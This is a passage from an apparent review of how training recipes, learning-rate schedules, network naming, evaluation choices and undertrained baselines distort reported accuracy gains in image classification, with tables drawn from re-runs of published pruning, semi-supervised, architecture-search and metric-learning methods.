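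Coakley and Gundersen write that they trained each network in this experiment for "11 different epoch counts", which suggests separate runs, but also that they saved the performance at several points during training, which suggests checkpoints of a single run. They don't clarify this in their appendix, but they do give the schedule there, which cuts the learning rate to a tenth after 50% of the total epochs and again after 75%. A checkpoint saved at epoch 100 of a 200-epoch run therefore comes from a network that has trained only at the highest rate, while a network trained in a separate 100-epoch run has had both cuts, at epochs 50 and 75.

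The accuracies probably come from separate runs. Accuracy normally jumps by several points soon after a tenfold cut in the learning rate, but ResNet-20 gained only 0.40 points between 100 and 125 epochs, less than the 0.62 it gained between 75 and 100. The 1.01 points are therefore most likely the accuracy lost by using a complete recipe of half the length.

Li, Yumer and Ramanan (2019), in *Budgeted Training*, measured how much the difference between a complete short run and an interrupted long one matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD and momentum, and their full recipe had 200 epochs with one tenfold cut at epoch 100. They then gave the network smaller budgets and handled the schedule in two ways. In one, they kept the original schedule and stopped early. In the other, they rescaled it. If t is the current update and T the number of updates allowed, the progress through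 the run is p = t/T, and a schedule f designed for T₀ updates becomes

learning rate at progress p = starting rate × f(pT₀)

so the cut always comes halfway through.

| Epochs | Original schedule, stopped early (%) | Rescaled schedule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.58 | 86.62 |
| 20 | 84.22 | 90.66 |
| 50 | 87.02 | 93.12 |
| 100 | 87.46 | 93.92 |
| 200 | 94.34 | 94.34 |

Training for 100 epochs instead of 200 lowered accuracy by 6.88 points with the original learning-rate schedule and by 0.42 points with the rescaled one. Someone who shortens a published recipe to save compute but leaves the learning-rate cuts at their original epochs will get a much worse baseline than if they had rescaled the schedule.

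Li and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient over the whole training set shrinks as the learning rate falls and almost vanishes when the rate reaches zero, whatever the training budget. A run that ends at a high rate therefore stops before the network has settled. After 200 epochs, the ResNet-18 reached 87.67% with a constant rate and 95.63% with one that fell linearly to zero. Reporting the best epoch of each run probably helps the constant schedule a little, because accuracy varies more between epochs when the rate stays high.

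The shape of the decline matters much less. Four schedules that decline smoothly to about zero, including the linear and cosine ones, scored between 95.40% and 95.63% after 200 epochs. Each was run only three times, with standard deviations of up to 0.21 points, so the differences are too small to rank them.

Exponential schedules, which multiply the learning rate by a fixed factor each epoch, were more sensitive to the budget. Li and colleagues rescaled these too. With a factor of 0.95, the rate ends about 28,000 times lower than it started, and with 0.99 about seven times lower. After 10 epochs, the 0.99 schedule reached 85.57% accuracy and the 0.95 schedule 75.75%. After 200 epochs, the 0.95 schedule was better, at 94.68% to 93.10%. A researcher who chose between these factors using 10-epoch trials would have picked the less accurate one for a 200-epoch run.

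Many papers cut the learning rate at fixed fractions of the training run. *Stepsize anything* (2025) describes the typical schedule, which lowers the rate to a tenth of its initial value after 50% of the epochs and to a hundredth after 75%. Coakley and Gundersen used this schedule. It adapts to any training length if the paper and its code give the cuts as fractions rather than epoch numbers.

Fixed warm-up periods can cause the same problem. AdEMAMix is a version of AdamW that adds a second, slower running average of the gradients and phases it in over a warm-up period. One AdEMAMix entry in the AlgoPerf contest used a warm-up of 500,000 updates, although the contest's tasks allow only roughly 8,000 to 113,000. The slower average therefore had almost no effect, and the entry behaved like a well-tuned AdamW. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026)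 ranks it second of 13. Another AdEMAMix entry, whose warm-up fit the length of each task, finished twelfth. Without a note about the warm-up, readers would credit AdEMAMix with a result that effectively came from AdamW.

### Optimiser rankings and training length

Training length can also change which optimiser looks best, though the evidence comes mainly from language models. Kasimbeg and colleagues summarise a comparison by Wen and three co-authors, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026), in which Muon led on shorter runs, while SOAP and Kron, which also use the structure of whole weight matrices, overtook it on longer ones. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports a similar change. Muon and SOAP did best at most short and intermediate lengths, and SOAP passed Muon in the longest runs of two models, with 51 million and 124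 million parameters.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models to compare optimisers at several training lengths. With a 124-million-parameter model and small batches, six optimisers beat AdamW after one billion tokens (pieces of words), and a variant of Muon did best. With longer training, AdEMAMix became the best and AdamW rose to second place.

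When an optimiser falls behind in longer runs, part of the reason may be that its settings were tuned on shorter ones. Semenov and colleagues tuned each optimiser on runs of 2.1 billion tokens and at first kept those settings for the longer runs. When they tuned again at 16.8 billion tokens, AdamW did better with β₂ = 0.999 than with the widely used 0.95. SOAP and the Muon variant also came closer to AdEMAMix in the longest runs with larger batches.

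The training lengths at which these rankings change will not be the same for image classification, where the networks and data are very different. But the ranking in the 50-epoch CIFAR-100 comparison of AdamW, Muon and Zeta described earlier may also depend on training length. Its results apply to 50 epochs, and quoting them beside a 200-epoch result assumes that the ranking would be the same at both lengths.

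### One name, several networks

Results tables identify a network by a name such as "ResNet-18" or "ViT-S", but a similar name can refer to a much larger or smaller network. Coakley and Gundersen list the number of weights in each of their ResNets:

| Network | Images used | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.27 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.85 |
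| ResNet-110 | CIFAR, 32 by 32 pixels | 1.73 |
| ResNet-18 | Larger photographs | 11.18 |
| ResNet-50 | Larger photographs | 23.52 |
| ResNet-101 | Larger photographs | 42.52 |

The number in a ResNet's name counts layers, not weights. ResNet-18 has about 41 times as many weights as ResNet-20 and more than six times as many as ResNet-110.

The difference comes from the width, the number of filters in each layer. ResNet-20 belongs to a family designed for CIFAR, with 16, 32 and 64 filters in its three stages. ResNet-18 belongs to one designed for ImageNet, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters in four stages. A layer of 3-by-3 filters with c₁ input channels and c₂ output channels has 9 × c₁ × c₂ weights. That is 36,864 weights for a layer in the widest stage of ResNet-20 and 2,359,296 for one in the widest stage of ResNet-18, which is more than the weights of eight complete ResNet-20s.

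Coakley and Gundersen's ResNet-20 averaged 91.19% on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs, and Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 95.63%. Much of that gap probably comes from ResNet-18's wider layers, though the training recipes and the images used for scoring also differed. A paper that proposes a new training method for a ResNet-18 and compares it with published "ResNet" results for the family designed for CIFAR, which includes ResNet-20, would start several points ahead.

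ResNet-18 exists in two forms. The ImageNet version begins with 7-by-7 filters that move two pixels at a time, followed by a pooling layer that halves the image's width and height again. These layers shrink a photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 56 by 56, but a CIFAR image from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8, and the later stages reduce the CIFAR image to a single point. CIFAR researchers therefore usually adapt the network. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), for example, uses 3-by-3 filters in the first layer and removes the first pooling layer. If the first layer also moves one pixel at a time, as in the usual adaptation, the residual stages process 16 times as many positions and need about 16 times as much computation.

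Readers have to check the description of the first layer or the code to tell which version a paper used. The total number of weights doesn't help, because the original first layer has 9,408 weights and the adapted one 1,728, a difference of less than 0.1% of the network.

A vision transformer's patch size, the number after the slash in its name, also matters. ViT-S/8 divides a CIFAR image into 16 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, while ViT-S/16 divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. Coakley and Gundersen list 21.67 million weights for both. A version with 4-by-4 patches would also be called ViT-S, but it would process 64 patches per CIFAR image instead of 16.

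### What the rest of the recipe is worth

Results on ImageNet gave early evidence that the training recipe could matter as much as the network. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.3% to 79.29%. Most of the changes affected training, such as a cosine learning-rate schedule and softer labels, but a few layers were also adjusted. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) reached 80.4% with an ordinary ResNet-50 by training longer with stronger augmentation. Papers that beat the old 75.3% had often trained their new networks with newer recipes, so some of their gains came from the recipe.

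Training recipes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still vary. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* trains for 200 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.1 and a cosine schedule, and holds out a tenth of the training images for validation. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) also uses 200 epochs and a cosine schedule, but starts SGD at a learning rate of 0.05 and uses Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image.

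*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) trains for 100 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01 and reports about 93% accuracy, more than two points below the best ResNet-18 figures. *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains for 300 epochs with random crops as the only augmentation. Its table of settings lists a learning rate of 0.01 but also a warm-up that ends at 0.1, so anyone reproducing the training must guess which is right.

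Even methods compared within one paper may be trained with different settings. On CIFAR-100, *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* uses a weight decay of 0.001 and a batch size of 128 for most optimisers, but 0.0005 and 256 for AdaFisher, a competing method. Those settings may be the best for AdaFisher, but a reader cannot tell from the accuracies alone how much of a gap comes from the different settings.

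The most precise measurements of how augmentation affects accuracy on CIFAR-10 come from Jordan (2024), *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*. Jordan used a small convolutional network with 1.97 million weights, built for fast training, and scaled the learning-rate schedule to the number of epochs. Jordan trained it 400 times with each of 48 recipes, so each mean accuracy is precise to about 0.014 percentage points. The table shows 12 of the recipes, all without averaging predictions at test time. Every recipe shifts the training images by up to two pixels.

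| Epochs | Shifts only (%) | Shifts and random mirroring (%) | Shifts, mirroring and Cutout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.31 | 93.10 | 92.04 |
| 20 | 92.82 | 93.74 | 93.38 |
| 40 | 93.01 | 94.01 | 94.10 |
| 80 | 93.06 | 94.12 | 94.43 |

Random mirroring raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points, with larger gains in longer runs. Cutout lowered accuracy by 1.06 points at 10 epochs and raised it by 0.31 at 80, with the effect turning positive between 20 and 40 epochs. A paper that tests an augmentation in short runs may therefore reject it while another that uses long runs recommends it, and both can be right. Increasing training from 10 to 80 epochs added 2.4 points with Cutout and 1.0 without it.

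The best and worst of the 48 recipes averaged 95.24% and 91.85%, a gap of 3.4 points for the same network. At 10 epochs, this network's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.16 points between seeds, whereas the accuracy of Coakley and Gundersen's ResNet-20 had an 11-point range. Short training therefore does not always give erratic results, and Jordan attributes the stability to how quickly the network converges.

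Jordan also measured the effects of two details that papers rarely mention. Most programs go through all the training images once per epoch in random order. This was 0.5 points better than the textbook form of SGD, which draws each image at random from the whole set, so that some images come up twice in an epoch and others not at all. The second detail is mirroring. Programs ordinarily decide at random whether to mirror each image in each epoch, so an image often appears the same way round several times in succession. Alternating strictly between the two versions was better in every setting, but by less than 0.2 points. With 400 runs per recipe these small gains are statistically clear, but someone who trains each version once would usually not notice them.

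Augmentations also affect each other. When Jordan trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 16 epochs with mild crops of the training images, mirroring added 2.8 points. With crops that could cover as little as 8% of the photograph, it added nothing. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports a similar effect on a method that softens the training labels by a varying amount. A method that improves results with a plain recipe can therefore give no gain with a modern one.

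### Seven changes to one recipe

An AI agent's log gives a less controlled but more complete picture of how a recipe builds up. The log appears in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), and the agent had to train a network in five minutes on a task with 100 classes, apparently CIFAR-100. It ran about 70 experiments and kept the changes that helped:

| Change | Accuracy after it (%) | Gain (points) |
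|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe for ResNet-18 | 64.28 | – |
| One-cycle schedule over 45 epochs | 78.16 | 13.88 |
| Averaging over mirrored test images | 79.20 | 1.04 |
| One more block in each of two stages | 79.46 | 0.26 |
| A different order of layers within each block | 80.04 | 0.58 |
| More filters per layer | 80.51 | 0.47 |
| New weight decay and softer labels | 80.95 | 0.44 |
| A new mix of two augmentations that combine images | 81.12 | 0.17 |

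A one-cycle schedule raises the learning rate to a peak and then lowers it almost to zero by the end of the run. The starting recipe also lowered the learning rate, using a cosine schedule with a warm-up. The agent stressed completing the full schedule in its notes, so the starting recipe probably scored low because the five minutes ran out before its schedule finished. If so, the 13.88-point gain is the same effect that Li and colleagues found when they stopped runs early.

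The later gains are much less certain, because changing the seed alone can often move a CIFAR-100 score by that much. The agent also chose each step because it had raised the score, which favours lucky runs. Averaging over mirrored images is an exception, since a researcher can apply it to an already trained network, and its gain is close to what Jordan measured.

The agent noted that heavy augmentation needed more epochs than five minutes allowed, which agrees with Jordan's Cutout results. By the last step, the agent had added blocks, reordered layers and widened the stages, so the network was no longer a ResNet-18 in the usual sense. If a paper called it "ResNet-18 with a better recipe", readers would think 1.3 points of accuracy came from training when they came from architectural changes.

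### Choices made when the score is read off

Researchers can change the reported accuracy after training without changing the network. The best-measured way is to average predictions over altered copies of each test image. Jordan's version uses six copies: the original, two shifted by one pixel in opposite diagonal directions, and the mirror images of all three. The original and its mirror image each count for a quarter of the final prediction, and the other four for an eighth each.

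Over 10,000 runs, averaging raised mean accuracy from 93.25% to 94.01%. The gain was smaller for better networks. Averaging raised a larger network's accuracy from 95.6% to 96.05%, or about 0.45 points. It also lowered the standard deviation between seeds from 0.157 to 0.128 points.

Jordan's comparison with ResNet-18 shows how much averaging can matter. Jordan's larger network scored 96.05% on CIFAR-10 with Cutout, and the highest ResNet-18 figure Jordan found in other papers was 96.01%. Jordan calls this comparison unfair as a test of which training method is better, because the standard ResNet-18 figure doesn't use averaging. Without averaging, Jordan's network would be about 0.4 points behind. Jordan's network also trained five to ten times faster, which was the purpose of the work.

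The table with this comparison gives ResNet-18 an accuracy of 95.55% without Cutout and 96.01% with it. Jordan took the two figures from different papers, so the 0.46-point gap also includes the effect of any other differences between their recipes. On CIFAR-100, both figures came from the paper that introduced Cutout, so the 0.50-point gain is a fair measurement of its effect.

Choosing which epoch to report can matter as much as averaging when the learning rate stays high. In the ten-epoch, constant-rate run by Erkek and colleagues described at the start, the best epoch scored 1.17 points above the last. When the rate falls to zero, the weights hardly move in the last epochs, so the best and last scores should be much closer. The advantage of reporting the epoch with the best test accuracy thus depends on the schedule, and it is larger when a paper's baseline recipe is poor.

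A validation set avoids this problem, but researchers must still choose whether to select the checkpoint by loss or by accuracy. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* and *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* both keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The loss can begin to rise while accuracy is still improving, because it also increases when the network becomes more confident in its mistakes. Choosing by loss can therefore select an earlier and less accurate network than choosing by accuracy.

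Holding out 5,000 images for validation also leaves fewer for training. With batches of 128, and counting only full batches, a 200-epoch run makes 70,200 weight updates on 45,000 images, compared with 78,000 on all 50,000. Two papers that both report 200 epochs can therefore differ by about a tenth in training images and weight updates.

Error rates often fall in proportion to n^(−a), where n is the number of training images. If a is between 0.3 and 0.5, adding the 5,000 images would lower an error rate of 5% by an estimated 0.15 to 0.25 points. The extra updates might lower it a little more.

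Extra data from outside the benchmark can have by far the largest effect. Coakley and Gundersen trained three sizes of vision transformer on two small datasets of photographs larger than CIFAR's, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on other images. Pretraining raised mean accuracy from 61.6–63.7% to 98.0–99.6% on Oxford Flowers, which has 102 kinds of flower, and from 86.6–88.4% to 97.1–98.3% on UC Merced, which has 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 classes.

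The two sets of runs also used different optimisers and training lengths, but these probably explain little of the 36-point gain. Both datasets are much smaller than CIFAR, so pretraining should help less on CIFAR. Coakley and Gundersen did not test it there because their pretrained networks required 224 by 224 pixel images.

The Flowers experiment also has an unusual split. The official dataset has 1,020 training images and 6,149 test images, and Coakley and Gundersen swapped the two to improve accuracy, so their networks trained on six times as many images. The swap doesn't undermine their study of seeds, which compares runs within the same split, but it means their 99.56% accuracy isn't comparable with results from the official split.

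### Typical sizes

The table below compares these effects with the variation between seeds. Given the seed spreads reported earlier, two runs of the same recipe will differ by less than about 0.4 points for Jordan's network, and about 0.6 points for Coakley and Gundersen's ResNet-20, in 95% of cases. The last column shows whether each effect exceeds this limit for its network. All figures are for CIFAR-10 except those for pretraining.

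| Choice | Typical effect (points) | Source | Larger than seed variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a vision transformer on other images | 9 to 36, on two small datasets | Coakley and Gundersen | Yes |
| Learning rate that falls to zero instead of staying constant | 8.0 | Li and colleagues | Yes |
| Rescaling a 200-epoch schedule to 100 epochs instead of stopping it early | 6.5 | Li and colleagues | Yes |
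| ResNet-110 instead of ResNet-20 | 2.4 | Coakley and Gundersen | Yes |
| Best epoch instead of last, constant learning rate | 1.2 | Erkek and colleagues | Unclear, from a single run |
| 200 epochs instead of 100 | 1.0 for ResNet-20, 0.7 for ViT-S/8 | Coakley and Gundersen | Yes for ResNet-20, borderline for ViT-S/8 |
| Random mirroring during training | 0.8 to 1.1 | Jordan | Yes |
| Averaging over six copies of each test image | 0.7 to 0.9 | Jordan | Yes |
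| Using every training image once per epoch | 0.5 | Jordan | Yes, narrowly |
| Cutout | −1.1 at 10 epochs, +0.3 at 80 | Jordan | Only at 10 epochs |
| Training on 50,000 images instead of 45,000 | 0.15 to 0.25 | Rough calculation above | No |
| Choice among four smooth schedules | Up to 0.2 | Li and colleagues | No |
| Alternating instead of random mirroring | Below 0.2 | Jordan | No |

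## Re-runs of published methods under one protocol

A gain that a paper credits to a new method may come partly from a better training recipe. Researchers can check this by retraining the published methods in one codebase, with the same recipe and the same amount of tuning, and comparing the new gains with the published ones. Several groups have done so in branches of image classification where papers had reported years of steady progress.

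### Eighty-one pruning papers

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster, and the remaining weights usually get some further training to recover the lost accuracy. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, collected the results of 81 papers to find out which pruning methods work best, and concluded that the published figures could not answer the question. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 networks, in 195 combinations. The most popular combination, VGG-16 on ImageNet, appears in 22 papers. The most common ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are:

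| Dataset | Network | Papers (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5-Caffe | 14 |
| MNIST | LeNet-300-100 | 12 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-VGG | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 5 |

Two of the 81 papers picked at random would have about a 3% chance of both testing ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. Even then, they might have removed different shares of the weights. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The same network name could also refer to different architectures. One 2017 paper described its LeNet-5-Caffe as having a layer of 800 units, which the original network does not have.

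Pruning papers often report the change in accuracy instead of the accuracy itself, to cancel out differences between starting networks. To test whether this works, Blalock and colleagues trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 twice with Adam, at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, and pruned each network with two rules. Global pruning removes the smallest weights anywhere in the network, and layerwise pruning removes the smallest weights within each layer. Layerwise pruning never did better than global on the same starting network. But layerwise pruning of the second network seemed to do better than global pruning of the first, even when measured by the change in accuracy. If those two results had appeared in separate papers, a reader could have wrongly concluded that layerwise pruning was the better rule.

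The team pruned more than 800 networks with five simple rules in a shared library called ShrinkBench. Near the point where accuracy collapses, a network pruned with one rule reached 88% on CIFAR-10 with one random seed and 61% with another. The five rules borrow ideas from published methods but do not reproduce any of them, so the experiments show how easily pruning comparisons go wrong but do not test any particular paper's claim. The survey also found some consistent results, including that pruning can shrink networks considerably with little loss of accuracy.

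Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, reported that several pruning papers had used severely sub-optimal hyperparameters. Papers still differ in how they use previously published figures. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) uses the same networks, datasets and pruning levels as earlier papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but compares its own runs with their published accuracies. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) includes a table of published ImageNet results but labels it as context, not matched evidence.

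### Claimed and remaining gains

Studies in three other fields re-trained published methods and measured how much of the reported gain remained. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) covers semi-supervised learning, in which a network learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) and *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) cover neural architecture search, in which a program chooses a network's layers. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) covers metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together for uses such as image search.

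| Study | Methods | Datasets | Held equal | Claimed gain | Gain in the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver and colleagues | 5 | CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels; SVHN (house numbers) with 1,000 | Network, optimiser, 1,000 tuning trials | 22.5 points for one method, the Π-Model, on CIFAR-10 | 3.9 points |
| Li and Talwalkar | DARTS and two kinds of random search | CIFAR-10; a language dataset | Set of possible networks, final recipe, roughly the computing time | DARTS 0.53 points ahead of random search on CIFAR-10 | 0.25 or 0.07 points, depending on the random search |
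| Yang and colleagues | 8 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three others | Each method's own recipe, used for both chosen and random networks | No common figure | At most 0.69 points on CIFAR-10 |
| Musgrave and colleagues | 14 | Photographs of birds, cars and products | Network, batch size, augmentation, 50 tuning steps | Often over 100% relative to the oldest method | 0 to 3.7 points, or under 5% |

### Where 22.5 points went

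Laine and Aila tested the Π-Model in a 2017 paper, using labels for only 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The method passes each image through the network twice, with different random augmentation and dropout, and adds a penalty to the loss when the two outputs differ. The penalty needs no labels, so the network can also learn from the unlabelled images. Laine and Aila reported an error rate of 34.85% with the labelled images alone and 12.36% with the Π-Model, a reduction of 22.49 points.

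Oliver and colleagues used a small Wide ResNet with about half as many weights as the network in most earlier papers. They gave the baseline and each method 1,000 trials of automated hyperparameter search, then replaced the settings it found with simpler ones that worked about as well. They trained each network for 500,000 updates with batches of 100. The baseline had an error rate of 20.26% and the Π-Model 16.37%, an improvement of 3.89 points, which is about a sixth of the published improvement.

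A figure from a third paper helps to separate the causes. Tarvainen and Valpola, who introduced a related method called Mean Teacher, trained what was ostensibly Laine and Aila's network on the same number of labels, and their baseline had an error rate of 20.66%. The published gain then divides into four parts:

| Comparison | Error rates (%) | Difference (points) | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
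| Laine and Aila's baseline and Tarvainen and Valpola's | 34.85 and 20.66 | 14.19 | Undertrained baseline |
| Tarvainen and Valpola's baseline and the re-run baseline | 20.66 and 20.26 | 0.40 | More tuning and a different network |
| Re-run baseline and re-run Π-Model | 20.26 and 16.37 | 3.89 | The method |
| Re-run Π-Model and published Π-Model | 16.37 and 12.36 | 4.01 | Unclear |

About 63% of the published gain came from the undertrained baseline. Tuning probably lowered the error rate by more than 0.40 points, because the re-run also used a smaller network, which may have raised it. No experiment measured the two effects separately.

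The last 4.01 points could come from the method or from the network. If the Π-Model did worse in the re-run because the network was smaller, a larger network would probably have helped the baseline too, and the difference should not be credited to the method. If Oliver and colleagues instead tuned the Π-Model less well than its inventors did, the method's gain could be as large as 7.9 points. Another published result supports the smaller gain. Sajjadi and two co-authors had reported that the same method lowered the error rate from 13.60% to 11.29%, a 17% reduction in errors, which is close to the 19% in the re-run and far from Laine and Aila's 65%.

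A weak baseline does not explain every shortfall in the re-run. Tarvainen and Valpola reported a gain of 8.35 points for Mean Teacher, but Oliver and colleagues measured 4.39. The baselines differed by only 0.4 points. Mean Teacher's own accuracy was 3.56 points lower in the re-run, which accounts for nearly all the difference in gain.

All five methods still beat the baseline on CIFAR-10, by between 2.5 and 7.1 points. Four of them also ranked in the same order as their published error rates, using Laine and Aila's figure for the Π-Model. Virtual adversarial training combined with a term that rewards confident predictions had the lowest error in both the published results and the re-run. Virtual adversarial training applies the consistency penalty to the tiny image change that would alter the output most. The re-run therefore supports the published ranking much better than the published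 size of the gains.

Oliver and colleagues also tried stronger baselines that used no unlabelled images. A larger network with heavy regularisation and Cutout had an error rate of 13.4%, lower than four of the five semi-supervised methods, although they call this comparison unfair because the networks differ. Their standard network had an error rate of 12.09%, lower than all five, when they pretrained it on a downsized copy of ImageNet, and 12.91% when they left out the 252 ImageNet classes that resemble CIFAR-10's.

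### Architecture search against random networks

An architecture-search result depends on the search space (the set of networks the program can choose from), the search method and how the chosen network is trained. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) therefore recommends two baselines. Random sampling takes one network from the space without testing any, which shows how good an average choice is. Random search tests many random networks and keeps the best.

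DARTS uses gradients to choose between layer types. The original paper reports an error rate of 2.76% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.29% for the best of 24 random networks. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS, nine days on one GPU, and stopped poor candidates early, so the search could test more than 700 networks. It found one with an average error rate of 3.03% over ten seeds. Their own run of DARTS gave 2.78%. This confirmed the published accuracy of DARTS, but about half of its lead over random search came from the small scale of the original random search.

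A second random search trained one set of weights that all the candidate networks shared, so testing each candidate took very little compute. It found a network with an error rate of 2.85%, only 0.07 points behind DARTS. Li and Talwalkar had adjusted this search in several steps. When they repeated it five more times, the average over all six runs was 2.92%. They also found that ranking networks after short training could be misleading. Of the four networks that their DARTS runs proposed, the best after 100 epochs was the worst after 600. They checked 12 architecture-search papers from major conferences, and none provided everything needed to repeat the work exactly, such as code and random seeds.

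The eight methods that Yang and colleagues studied have different search spaces and recipes, so they left each method with its own code and settings. They then compared the average accuracy of eight networks the method found with that of eight random networks from the same space. Seven of the eight methods beat random sampling on CIFAR-10, by at most 0.69 points. Across five datasets, the networks found by the methods were worse than random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset. PDARTS beat random sampling on all five datasets, by 0.2% to 1.2% in relative terms.

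Random networks do so well because the search spaces contain few bad ones. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. At that spread, the difference between two averages of eight networks has a standard error of about 0.11 points, so a gain of less than about 0.2 could be due to chance. They also trained eight random networks with a plain recipe and then with every popular addition, such as Cutout, learned augmentation and 1,500 epochs. The additions raised accuracy by more than 3 points, and the best of the eight reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record at the time.

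Later work on architecture search has given similar results. Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025), in *confopt*, compared seven search methods on nine variations of the DARTS space and found that the methods' rankings differed substantially across the variations. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compared random search with evolutionary search, using the same starting network and recipe, and each method did better on three tasks.

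### A low baseline that papers kept copying

The oldest method in Musgrave and colleagues' comparison is the contrastive loss from 2006, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart. They traced some of its low published scores to the code of a 2016 paper. That code used only N/2 pairs from a batch of N images, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs when N is 32. It also set the threshold for the related triplet loss to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of retraining models with the old losses.

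Some papers also gave their own method an advantage. A widely cited 2017 paper used a ResNet-50 while its competitors used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet finds a matching car 43.5% of the time, against 33.9% for GoogleNet. The published code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which added 2 points on the bird dataset according to a comment in the code. The paper does not mention the freezing.

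Musgrave and colleagues tuned every loss by cross-validation, each time training on three-quarters of the training classes and validating on the rest, and then ran the best settings ten times. On the birds, the 2006 loss had the highest accuracy of all 14 methods, at 68.1%. The best newer losses beat it by 3.7 points on the cars (85.5% to 81.8%) and by 3.1 on the products (76.2% to 73.1%). These gaps are several times wider than the 95% confidence intervals, so the field had made some progress since 2006, though far less than its papers reported. These scores combine the outputs of four networks. With single networks, the largest gap was 4.9 points.

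### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Undertrained baselines are still common and now also appear in model zoos, which are public collections of trained networks with a stored accuracy for each. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compares the stored CIFAR-100 accuracies of 19 networks with those of freshly trained copies. For the four networks selected as targets, the stored accuracies were on average 12.8 points below those of the fresh copies. One apparent gain of 9.0 points over a stored accuracy became a loss of 3.9 points against the fresh copy. Only about a fifth of a gain over a stored baseline remained after retraining, although this estimate comes from a single protocol.

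The largest apparent gains tended to come with the worst baselines (correlation 0.75), so someone who searches a model zoo for the biggest improvement will tend to pick networks that were trained badly.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, re-tuned methods that train networks to be provably robust, meaning that no sufficiently small change to an image can alter the predicted label. These methods trade ordinary accuracy against robustness, and earlier papers usually reported one point on that trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method the same tuning budget and mapped its full trade-off curve. Most methods, including two leading ones on CIFAR-10, did better than their original papers reported, which suggests that they had not been tuned enough. Recent progress was much smaller than those papers suggested, especially for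 larger image changes, and no method was best everywhere.

Dataset distillation condenses a training set into a few synthetic images. Recent methods label each image with another network's probabilities for every class (soft labels) instead of a single class. *DD-Ranking* (2025) finds that randomly chosen real images with soft labels usually give higher accuracy than images from baseline distillation methods. A comparison that uses soft labels for only one of the methods therefore mostly measures the effect of the labels.

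*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) repeats a published experiment that added augmentations to a chest X-ray classifier in five steps, with three seeds per step. All five scores were lower than the published ones, but by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. As in the original, nearly all the gain came from the first two steps. The differences among the three highest-scoring steps were too small to distinguish from chance.

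### Objections to re-runs

Someone who re-trains another group's method may do it badly. *Beyond Execution* (2026), an audit of replications carried out by language models, describes a case in which the model trained a vision transformer from scratch on a small dataset, without the large-scale pretraining that the original paper relied on. Accuracy fell by 20 points and ordinary convolutional networks did better, the reverse of the original conclusion. Poor re-training could also explain Oliver and colleagues' lower scores for the Π-Model and Mean Teacher, though the problem would be milder.

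Poor tuning lowers accuracy, however, so it cannot explain why the baselines in these studies scored higher than published. A re-run that gets 20.26% error where a paper reported 34.85% shows that the old baseline was weak, however well the new method was tuned. The new method's remaining gain is less certain because it does depend on that tuning. The estimate is most convincing when the re-run first reproduces the method's published accuracy, as Li and Talwalkar did for DARTS. Kaulen and colleagues also avoided the problem, since many of the methods they re-tuned did better than in the original papers.

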